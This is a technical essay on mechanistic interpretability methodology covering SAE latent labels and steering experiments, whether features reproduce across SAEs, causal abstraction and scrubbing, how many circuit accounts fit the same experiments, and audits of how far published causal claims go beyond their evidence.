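They labelled one latent in Qwen3-1.7B "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on passages like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then steered with it while asking the model questions such as "Are you sentient?":

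| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Going by the label, positive strengths should have produced more disclaimers, but they produced fewer. At +500, the model often wrote in a contemplative voice instead, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the latent is usually active, not what the direction causes.

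The researchers acknowledge that the model repeats itself at a steering strength of +1000, so the 0% result there means little. At +500, a standard check for loops found no problems, but only 12 of the 96 answers had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. These strengths are also large compared with the residual stream's average length on these prompts, which was about 1,577. The results also did not meet the rule for a switch of voice that the researchers had set in advance.

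They regard a latent in Gemma 2 2B as the clean case. At a strength of −200, answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed about as varied as normal. However, this latent's label also mentions disclaimers, and subtracting a disclaimer direction should reduce disclaimers. The two voices also overlap, since every answer used "we" and most still contained a disclaimer. This result is therefore compatible with the label, though the label doesn't predict the "we". The result that contradicts the label comes from mostly degraded text.

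In Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the disclaimer latent and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Subtracting any one at a strength of 500 left a soup recipe intact, but subtracting all three produced recipes with lines like "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

Three pushes add up to a bigger push, so they also compared interventions that disturb the residual stream by about the same amount:

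| Subtracted | Completions with placeholder text |
|---|---|
| The three latents, 500 each | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy latent alone, 1000 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions, 1000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three latents, 500 each | 0 of 360 |

The first row clearly differs from the random directions, so the size of the push doesn't explain the placeholders. The evidence that the three latents matter *only* jointly is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap, and in one of the matched comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, a single latent did about as much damage as three. The other sets of latents also damaged the text, often more, but in other ways. The search for placeholders used patterns such as "Vc." followed by a number, which seem to come from the outputs of the three latents, so it may have missed other kinds of filler.

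Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say that the three latents are jointly necessary for text with real content. I don't think the experiment shows this, because subtraction, unlike ablation, can push a latent far below zero, and a philosophy-of-mind latent is presumably already close to zero while the model writes a soup recipe. Setting the three latents to zero on the recipe prompts would be a better test. If the recipes stayed intact, the damage from subtraction would not be evidence of how the model normally writes recipes.

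### Would another SAE find the same latent?

So far, each label has described a fixed latent. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by the directions the SAEs read and once by the directions they write. They counted a pair as the same feature if both methods chose it and its cosine similarity was above 0.7 in both.

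By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these latents had clear descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

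Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller SAEs, longer training, and an older design that penalises the sum of the activations. Earlier studies of that design in GPT-2 had reported over 90% overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that common features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary more.

High overlap can also be an artefact. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines a type of SAE with a reputation for stability and finds that, in the published comparisons, every run began with the same output directions. Some of the agreement therefore existed before training. Cosine similarity can also inflate the overlap. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, but subtracting the average activation, say (10, 0, 0), makes them perpendicular.

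Changing the size of an SAE also changes its latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some reduced the smaller SAE's error, which means they carried information it had missed. Others increased the error because they duplicated information it already had. Some of these were narrower versions of one latent in the smaller SAE, and others combined several of its latents.

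They give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training rewards having few active latents, so it favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even if the model itself keeps colour and shape separate.

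Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the direction can be described as a sum of simpler ones, but not that the model handles the parts separately, since later layers might still respond to "Einstein" as a unit.

### Direction, subspace or causal profile

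To say that two SAEs found the same feature, or that one of them missed it, we need a criterion for when two features are the same. The simplest criterion is direction, which works reasonably well when the directions differ only slightly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents close to the direction a probe uses tend to steer about equally well.

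This answer fails for the blue square. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, their sum has a cosine similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each of them. With a threshold of 0.7, "blue square" would be the same feature as both "blue" and "square", although those two have a similarity of zero. But two things that are identical to a third must be identical to each other. A higher threshold would exclude this case, but small differences could still add up along a longer chain of features. Paulo and Belrose's one-to-one pairing avoids the contradiction only by giving "blue square" a single partner, and the choice between "blue" and "square" would be arbitrary.

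Perhaps different SAEs instead recover the same *subspace*, the set of all combinations of a few directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives this answer in its title. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents represented the days of the week as a circle. Suppose one SAE covers that circle with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs have a similarity of cos 60° = 0.5, so no pair meets a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same plane, so it seems right to say that both SAEs found the days of the week.

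The plane doesn't show which day the model is representing, though. If another model had Monday where this one has Tuesday, the plane would be the same. A subspace can identify a variable, such as the day, but not one of its values, such as Monday. Reproducibility is also easy to achieve with large subspaces. The whole residual stream is the same in every run, but we wouldn't call it a concept.

The remaining option is to identify a feature by its *causal profile*, which is what activates it and what changing it does. This works for the "war" feature, whose inputs and outputs are both part of what it is. A function-like latent can also count as one feature even though its effect on the logits varies, provided the profile is expressed as a rule.

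A toy network from Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, provides a harder test. Networks with fewer dimensions than features sometimes store two features, A and B, as opposite directions on the same line. If A is +1 and B is −1, an SAE latent that writes +1 is active when A is present and zero when B is present, because its activation can't be negative. Ablating the latent while B is present does nothing. But subtracting its direction from the stream moves the stream towards −1, and the network outputs B. Bal found five such pairs, in which steering through the latent affected B very specifically although the latent never responded to B.

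Whether the latent stands for A alone or for both A and B depends on which interventions its causal profile includes. It stands for A alone if the profile includes only values that the latent can take, and for B as well if the profile includes pushes in either direction. Anyone comparing causal profiles therefore has to specify which interventions count. The latent would be useless for detecting B when monitoring a model, but it could be used to steer toward either concept. For explaining what the model normally does, the A-only reading is better, because the network never produces B by subtracting this latent.

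I think a causal profile is the best of the three answers for claims about concepts, while the direction helps locate the feature in one particular model. We can also use the profile to decide how to treat latents that appear in only one SAE. For example, a researcher could ablate the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations, record how the model's predictions on those citations change, and look for a group of latents in the other SAE that is active on the same citations and has the same effect when ablated. If such a group exists, both SAEs captured the feature but divided it differently; otherwise, the second SAE probably missed it. If ablating the original latent changes nothing, its label may still describe the citations correctly, but there is no evidence yet that the model uses the latent to process them.

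## Can different accounts of the parts fit the same experiments?

Two SAEs can divide up the same feature differently and still have the same effect. Similarly, two researchers may agree on which components make up the circuit for a task, and on every result of changing those components together, but disagree about what each one does.

Exclusive or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden units could compute it in at least two ways:

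| Account | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-both | a OR b | a AND b | first AND NOT second |
| Two-case | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | first OR second |

Both accounts give the right output on all four inputs. Under either account, setting both units to 0 makes the output 0, and copying both units' values from a run on another input gives the output for that input. Repeating these experiments can't show which account is right.

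Copying one unit's value from one run into another can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose we copy the first unit's value from a run on a = 0, b = 1 into a run on a = 1, b = 0. On the not-both account, the first unit is 1 in both runs, so the output stays at 1. On the two-case account, the first unit drops from 1 to 0, and since the second unit is already 0, the output becomes 0.

Ablating one unit can also distinguish the two accounts, but only on the right input. Both accounts predict that setting the first unit to 0 when a = 1 and b = 0 will give an output of 0. If the first unit is set to 0 when a = 0 and b = 1, the not-both account predicts 0 and the two-case account predicts 1.

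*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if its results would be measurably different under every mechanism that makes the claim false. Otherwise, collecting more data doesn't help.

### Matching an algorithm to activations

*Causal abstraction* turns the one-unit swap into a general method. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because we have its weights. What we lack is a simpler description that people can follow and that is still true of the network. To test a candidate, a researcher

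1. writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables,
2. proposes a mapping that says which activations hold each variable,
3. picks a base input and a donor input, and works out what the algorithm would output on the base if one variable had its value from the donor,
4. runs the network on the base with the corresponding activations copied from the donor, and
5. repeats this for many pairs and counts how often the network gives the predicted output.

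Step 4 is an *interchange intervention*, and the count in step 5, as a share of all pairs, is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

*MIB* gives an example from addition. Adding 17 and 25 by the school method requires carrying a one into the tens column, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If some activations in the model hold the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. An answer of 77 would mean that the copy had transferred the second sum's whole answer. This test is more demanding than an ablation because the model has to give one particular wrong answer.

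Interventions on the carry had limited success. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best mapping at the best layer gave the predicted answer for 66% of pairs, compared with 46% for copying the whole activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the best figure was 46%. Perhaps these models don't add by carrying a one, or perhaps they represent the carry somewhere the methods didn't cover.

A variable for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question scored higher, at 84% in Llama and 88% in Gemma. But the algorithm in that test uses a lookup table to find the position, so even a perfect score would not show how the model finds it.

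### Testing a whole hypothesis

An interchange test often targets one variable, whereas the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole hypothesis at once by making every replacement that the hypothesis implies is harmless. A part that supposedly doesn't matter gets its activation from a random input, and one that supposedly computes some value gets its activation from a random input on which that value is the same. The researcher does this at every step from the output back to the inputs, so one run may combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

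Suppose a network computes XOR by the two-case method, but a researcher proposes the not-both account. On a = 1, b = 0, the first unit supposedly computes a OR b, which is 1 for three of the four inputs. Scrubbing therefore draws the unit's value from one of those three inputs, but only one of them gives the unit's actual value. Scrubbing both units on all four inputs lowers the accuracy from 100% to 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

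The vaguer hypothesis that the two units *together* compute XOR is true and scores 100%, but it doesn't specify what either unit does. A reply to *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, an online critique, similarly argues that scrubbing can distinguish between the sorting algorithms quicksort and mergesort if the hypothesis breaks the algorithm into separate steps.

In practice, hypotheses tend to recover less of a model's performance as they become more specific. Redwood Research studied a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. A hypothesis that specified how two of its heads work recovered 88% of the model's performance, and one that specified how a third head works recovered 84%. Combining them recovered 72%. For induction heads in another small model, the simple account recovered only 35%. Revising the account so that the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of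 one, along with several other changes, raised this to 86%, so "induction head" had been a rather incomplete description of what these heads do.

A high score can still be misleading. Scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also miss parts that suppress an answer, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, because leaving them out of the hypothesis can offset the effect of other omissions. Averages can hide errors that cancel. For example, a model that always outputs a is right on half of the XOR inputs. If a researcher wrongly claims that it outputs b, scrubbing swaps in inputs with the same b, and the model is still right half the time.

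One of the method's developers later wrote that its results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several toy models. These claims are compatible, and neither shows how many other explanations would have scored equally well.

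### How many accounts pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the different accounts of a network's parts that fit the same experiments. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to check every possible circuit. They searched both from circuits to the algorithms they might implement and from candidate algorithms to the parts of the network that might implement them.

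Researchers first looked for circuits by running each subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with the gates that feed into it. Each circuit had an average of 536 such readings, for a total of about 45,500.

Researchers started with two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. A single swap was enough to choose between two fixed accounts of two fixed units, but it is much less decisive when the researcher can also choose which neurons to swap.

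As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Not all of these accounts make rival claims about roles, though. For example, a neuron whose activation is a + b, which can be 0, 1 or 2, is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on" and an AND gate if only 2 does. "Adds a and b" describes the neuron more accurately than either label. Méloux and colleagues also count two accounts as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different parts of a network, although a network could hold the same value in both places.

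The parts that read a neuron can rule out some labels. Suppose the rest of the network is

h1 = a + b

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h1 − 2 · h2

Here h2 is an AND gate. If h1 were one too, both gates would be off for (0, 0) and (1, 0), but the output is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. OR is therefore the only label left for h1. Méloux and colleagues' search already includes this kind of check, so the 45,500 readings are the ones that passed it.

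Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not pick out one account, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a very different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rate them equally.

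When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute one or more logic gates at once, the number of accounts per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. But the networks trained on more gates were different networks from those trained on one, and presumably had less spare capacity. The result therefore doesn't show that testing an existing component on more tasks would eliminate as many accounts, though it might.

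### Are there many circuits in language models too?

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a model on two-step questions. In one, the model has to identify the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba, and then use that to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a run on the first step alone. This often made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the final one. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

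Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the full group of neurons reversed the preference for 28 of 32 questions. For 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

Different sets of neurons can each be enough to reverse the preference even when a single account describes what all the neurons do. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons shifts the preference by 1 logit, and that reversing it takes 3.5. Then any four neurons are enough, so there are 495 smallest sufficient sets, but the same description fits every neuron. Yavuz's groups were roughly like this. Adding up the neurons' individual effects and scaling the total down by about a fifth predicted the subsets' effects fairly well.

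Another of his groups shows the opposite danger. Zeroing its 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to reworded and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. This group seems to provide something the answer depends on without carrying information about which answer is right.

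Sometimes a strict criterion picks out a single set of heads. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six are at least 98.9% accurate on the IOI task. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads could carry the answer from one prompt into another, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. With a stricter threshold, some of the five also needed three. This greatly reduces the number of candidate sets, but it doesn't show what either head in the pair does.

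Different circuits can also be versions of the same circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that circuits from different defensible analyses were not interchangeable. The two studies don't contradict each other because they varied different things, but researchers evidently have to test whether two circuits are equivalent.

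A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how it is scored. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only those in the circuit, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A list of components can therefore look like a good explanation because of connections that the circuit doesn't include.

### How much freedom should the mapping have?

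So far, a variable has corresponded to some neurons or to a direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They prove that any algorithm then matches any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite strings of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
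- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The algorithm's steps can be lined up in order with the network's layers.
- The network performs the task.

If each hidden state identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can assign each state the value the algorithm would have for that input, as if from a lookup table. After a swap, the mapping can also supply a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The match is then stronger evidence about the mapping than about the network.

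Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on the IOI task, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, because these models violate its last assumption.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions removed most of the problem. As a 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the linear mapping's accuracy rose with the model's and was close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction in general, since there is evidence that models encode some information non-linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some restriction is unavoidable. Without one, any two models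 that computed the same function would count as having the same interpretation.

Generalisation is another check, and it depends less on an assumption about how models store information. The flexible mappings worked on new sentences with names from the training data but failed on names that weren't in it, a failure that tests using only the training names would have missed. A mapping that had found where the model represents the order of names should work with any names.

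### Benchmarks and automated researchers

Researchers can test whether a method finds a known circuit by building a model around that circuit. *MIB* includes such a model for the IOI task and scores methods by how well they rank the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Patching each connection separately and measuring its exact effect scored 0.28, although this method scored best in GPT-2 small at finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

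*MIB* suggests that using fewer examples may have hurt this method's results, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. The two scores show that even exact measurements of individual effects can point to the wrong parts. But because the scores come from different models, they don't prove that reproducing behaviour is a bad guide to the true circuit.

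There is no comparable answer key for roles, so researchers usually compare proposed roles with those that experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an automated researcher on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and gave it the components of six published circuits. The system examined attention patterns, patched activations, wrote new prompts and proposed a role for each component. Its answers often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that was given one fixed batch of results.

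One weakness of the comparison is that Claude could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. Memory can't explain everything, though, because performance fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues replaced more than about 70% of the evidence with scrambled results.

The published roles may also be wrong or incomplete, so a disagreement with the experts is not always the agent's mistake. Earlier work labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Several heads in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box also did not consistently behave as described.

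As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swapped weights between heads. If two heads perform the same operation, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They swapped the weights that direct attention separately from those that determine what a head writes, and then scored how well a grouping keeps interchangeable heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (average) |
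|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups always score higher than random ones, so they capture something real, but none of the scores is high. The test can mislead. Swapping the weights of two heads can be harmless if neither matters much on the test prompts, and two heads with the same role may not be interchangeable if they sit in different layers and read differently encoded information. Like Wang and colleagues' three criteria for the IOI circuit, the test also can't show whether the labels are correct.

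### Which arguments narrow the choice?

The most effective arguments for one account over another concern a single part's inputs and outputs. In the XOR example, swapping one unit rules out one of the two accounts. Reading the unit's weights can also rule one out, without running the network, because a unit that switches on when a + b reaches 1 computes a OR b, while one that switches on when a − b reaches 1 computes a AND NOT b.

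In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues tested the name movers' weights and the S-inhibition heads' signals. Each of these tests also rules out particular rival accounts, such as one in which a head merely writes "some woman's name", but nobody has listed all the rivals, so we can't say what fraction is left.

Requiring a mapping to be linear, or to work on new names, eliminates many spurious matches, including the perfect ones in untrained models. These requirements are more useful for deciding whether a variable is present than for choosing between two accounts that both satisfy them.

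Finer measurements might also help tell the accounts apart. In the network with output h1 − 2 · h2, copying h1 from (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) raises the output from 1 to 2. If h1 were an OR gate, the output would stay at 1, because OR is 1 for both inputs. The account that h1 adds a and b predicts the change exactly. A researcher who recorded only whether the output was above 0.5 would have missed the change.

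None of these studies measures how many accounts remain once researchers combine such arguments. Méloux and colleagues' small networks would be a good place to find out. Researchers could discard any of the 45,500 readings that conflict with the weights or mispredict the exact output after a one-neuron swap, then count the rest.

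## Do published role claims go beyond their evidence?

A paper goes beyond its evidence if it reports one account of a component as fact when other accounts fit the same experiments. Two position papers from 2026 checked samples of published work for signs of this. One graded the wording of the claims, and the other looked for the assumptions behind them.

### Three kinds of causal question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, start from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels. They illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some requests:

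- **Association:** do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? A probe can answer this without changing anything.
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? This takes an ablation, a patch or steering.
- **Counterfactual:** the model complied with this particular harmful prompt. Would it have refused if the activations had been different?

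Evidence from one level doesn't generally answer a question at the next. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to name their *estimand*, the quantity that would answer their question if computed exactly. For an ablation, this might be the average change in the refusal rate over a stated set of prompts. By their standard, a researcher who patches name mover 9.6 can write that intervening on the head changes IOI behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the head is the IOI mechanism.

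Even an estimand at the right level can be consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for explanations that can't be distinguished with the available experiments. For example, "this head copies a name" and "this head boosts whichever name is already leading" belong to the same class until someone changes which name is leading.

### Grading the verbs

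Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and graded each one twice, once for the method and once for the wording:

| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probing, inspecting attention, noting when a latent is active | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2 | Ablation, patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3 | Causal scrubbing, necessity tests, uniqueness proofs | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

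gap = max(0, wording level − method level)

A paper that reports ablating a head has a gap of 0 if it says the head "mediates" a behaviour, and a gap of 1 if it says the head "computes" something. A probing paper that uses the word "encodes" has a gap of 2.

Of the 185 scorable claims, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one level and 23 had a gap of two. Overall, 53.5% had a gap (95% interval roughly 44% to 63%). Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%. Claims in abstracts did no worse than claims elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

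Joshi and colleagues call these gaps *potential* because they graded the words rather than what the writers meant. "Encodes" often just means that a probe can read out the information, and "the circuit" may mean "the circuit we found". A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower the grade. When they excused the 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They say that nobody should cite the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

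The grades are uncertain too. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations with human oversight. When seven models graded the same claims from the same instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper is also inconsistent about its most important verb, "encodes". The annotation guide puts it at level 3, but the checklist for researchers at the end treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the checklist, the probing paper would have no gap.

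The guide's treatment of weights is a bigger problem for role claims. One of its worked examples places weight analysis at level 1, so a claim about an operation can be rated two levels too strong if its evidence comes from the weights. Yet Wang and colleagues' weight-based copying test did more than any ablation to show that the name movers copy names. The levels sort evidence by how a researcher obtained it, but support for a role depends more on which rival operations the evidence excludes. The equivalence class is therefore more useful than the levels for judging role claims.

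### Does ablation show necessity?

In Heimersheim and Nanda's usage, a component is necessary if noising it breaks the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues ask for more. They say that a set of components S is necessary on an input x₀ if the output would have been different without it:

y(x₀, with h_S set to 0) ≠ y(x₀)

This is a statement about one particular run, so they place it at the counterfactual level. In their guide, "necessary" is one level too strong for an ablation.

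The caution makes sense in medicine. Suppose half the patients who get a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't get it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure half the patients and keep the other half from recovering. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the trial, because they can't both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

Pearl's method for such questions has three steps. *Abduction* works out the unobserved conditions behind what happened, *action* changes the variable of interest, and *prediction* computes the new outcome under the same conditions. Joshi and colleagues say that patching performs only the second step.

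But in a network that computes logits from a prompt, there is nothing to work out in the first step because, as McGrath and colleagues explain, the input is the only outside condition and everything else follows from it. Asiaee (2026) likewise shows in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the input and the intervention together determine the activations and the output. The third step is then just the rest of the forward pass.

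Joshi and colleagues' general principle rests on a theorem, described in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), that two causal models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. This matters when someone has only the results of interventions and must guess the equations. But a network's weights give the equations, and *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that a fully specified causal model allows counterfactual reasoning.

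Their argument doesn't seem to hold for this case. Running the same prompt with and without S shows whether ablating S changes the output for that prompt. A researcher who reports only an average over prompts still has these individual results but leaves them out of the report.

The argument is stronger in three other situations. One is when the researcher hasn't specified what stays fixed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the logit difference fell further if they also held the backup heads at their normal outputs. Each result is a definite answer to a different counterfactual question, and "without the name movers" could describe either question.

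Sampled text is another. A model often picks its next word at random according to the probabilities, so a second run can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the ablation. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) deals with this by writing the choice as

next token = the token i with the largest (logit_i + noise_i)

and keeping the noise the same in both runs. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 2 and noise of 0.3, and "John" has a logit of 1 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes "Mary". If an ablation lowers the logit of "Mary" to 1.5, her total is 1.8 and the model writes "John". With the same noise, the ablation must be responsible.

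In the third situation, the question depends on a concept. "Would Gemma have answered if it had not regarded the film as unfamiliar?" has no definite answer until someone establishes which activations amount to regarding a film as unfamiliar. In this case, Joshi and colleagues are right that being able to intervene isn't enough.

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, also questions what it should mean to run a network "without" certain neurons. Setting neurons to zero usually creates a combination of activations that no input would produce. Bleher instead changes the input of a small network until the chosen neurons stop activating, and lets the other activations change too. This answers a different question, because the network is now processing another input, but each combination of activations along the way is one that an input can produce.

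### Uniqueness and generalisation

None of this means that S is the only way to produce the behaviour. With max(a, b), for instance, either part is enough. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate requirement, and say in an appendix that failing to rule out other circuits isn't a mismatch between levels. But their annotation guide puts "the circuit" at level 3, so by their own account some of the gaps they count are not gaps between levels.

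Generalisation is separate again. Asiaee treats the result of an intervention study as an average over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions. If each score lies between 0 and 1, the number of independent tests needed to estimate the average to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, is at most

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A sample of 738 prompts is therefore enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence, how often an ablation changes the answer. But the estimate applies only to the population the prompts were drawn from, so we can't learn what the head does in a legal contract by testing it on two-name sentences, however many we use.

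Correcting the treatment of necessity would probably leave most of the gaps that Joshi and colleagues found. They say most of the one-level gaps come from patching studies that describe components with verbs like "performs", "moves" and "inhibits". These verbs go beyond a patching effect by describing the operation a component carries out, not what would happen without it. For example, knowing that the model would have completed a particular sentence differently without head 9.6 doesn't tell us whether the head copies names.

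### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a remedy from econometrics, where researchers are expected to state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from their data. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

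They first audited ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of research. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions informally and four stated none. In eight of the ten, a score such as faithfulness wholly or partly replaced an explanation of why the result supported the causal claim.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers, and again neither found such a section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, where a section in the body of a paper wouldn't normally show up. The zero out of 30 therefore adds very little to the zero out of ten.

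The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu think this supports their case, because clear statements would be easy to recognise, but the disagreement could equally result from giving the coders only abstracts. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers in which a score replaced an assumption, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements. They acknowledge that such a small, hand-picked sample can't show how common the problem is.

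A paper can also test an assumption without a section on it. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' IOI study. But the study's completeness search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model behave differently. This looks like a test of the first assumption, and one that the circuit failed.

What the IOI paper lacks is a statement of how this failure affects its causal claim, which Lin and Liu's proposed norm would require. Researchers would have to

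1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association,
2. name the strategy that is supposed to support a causal claim,
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one,
4. give, for each core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

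This would help with claims about whole circuits. It would help less with claims about roles, because none of the three assumptions for patching is about an operation, so all three could be true even if the heads had the wrong labels. To fix this, the list would also have to include the rival operations in a role specification.

### Does it matter, if the method works?

Some researchers think the field has worried too much about finding the true account of a model's parts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering. They recommend choosing a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards a real goal, and using the simplest method that succeeds at it.

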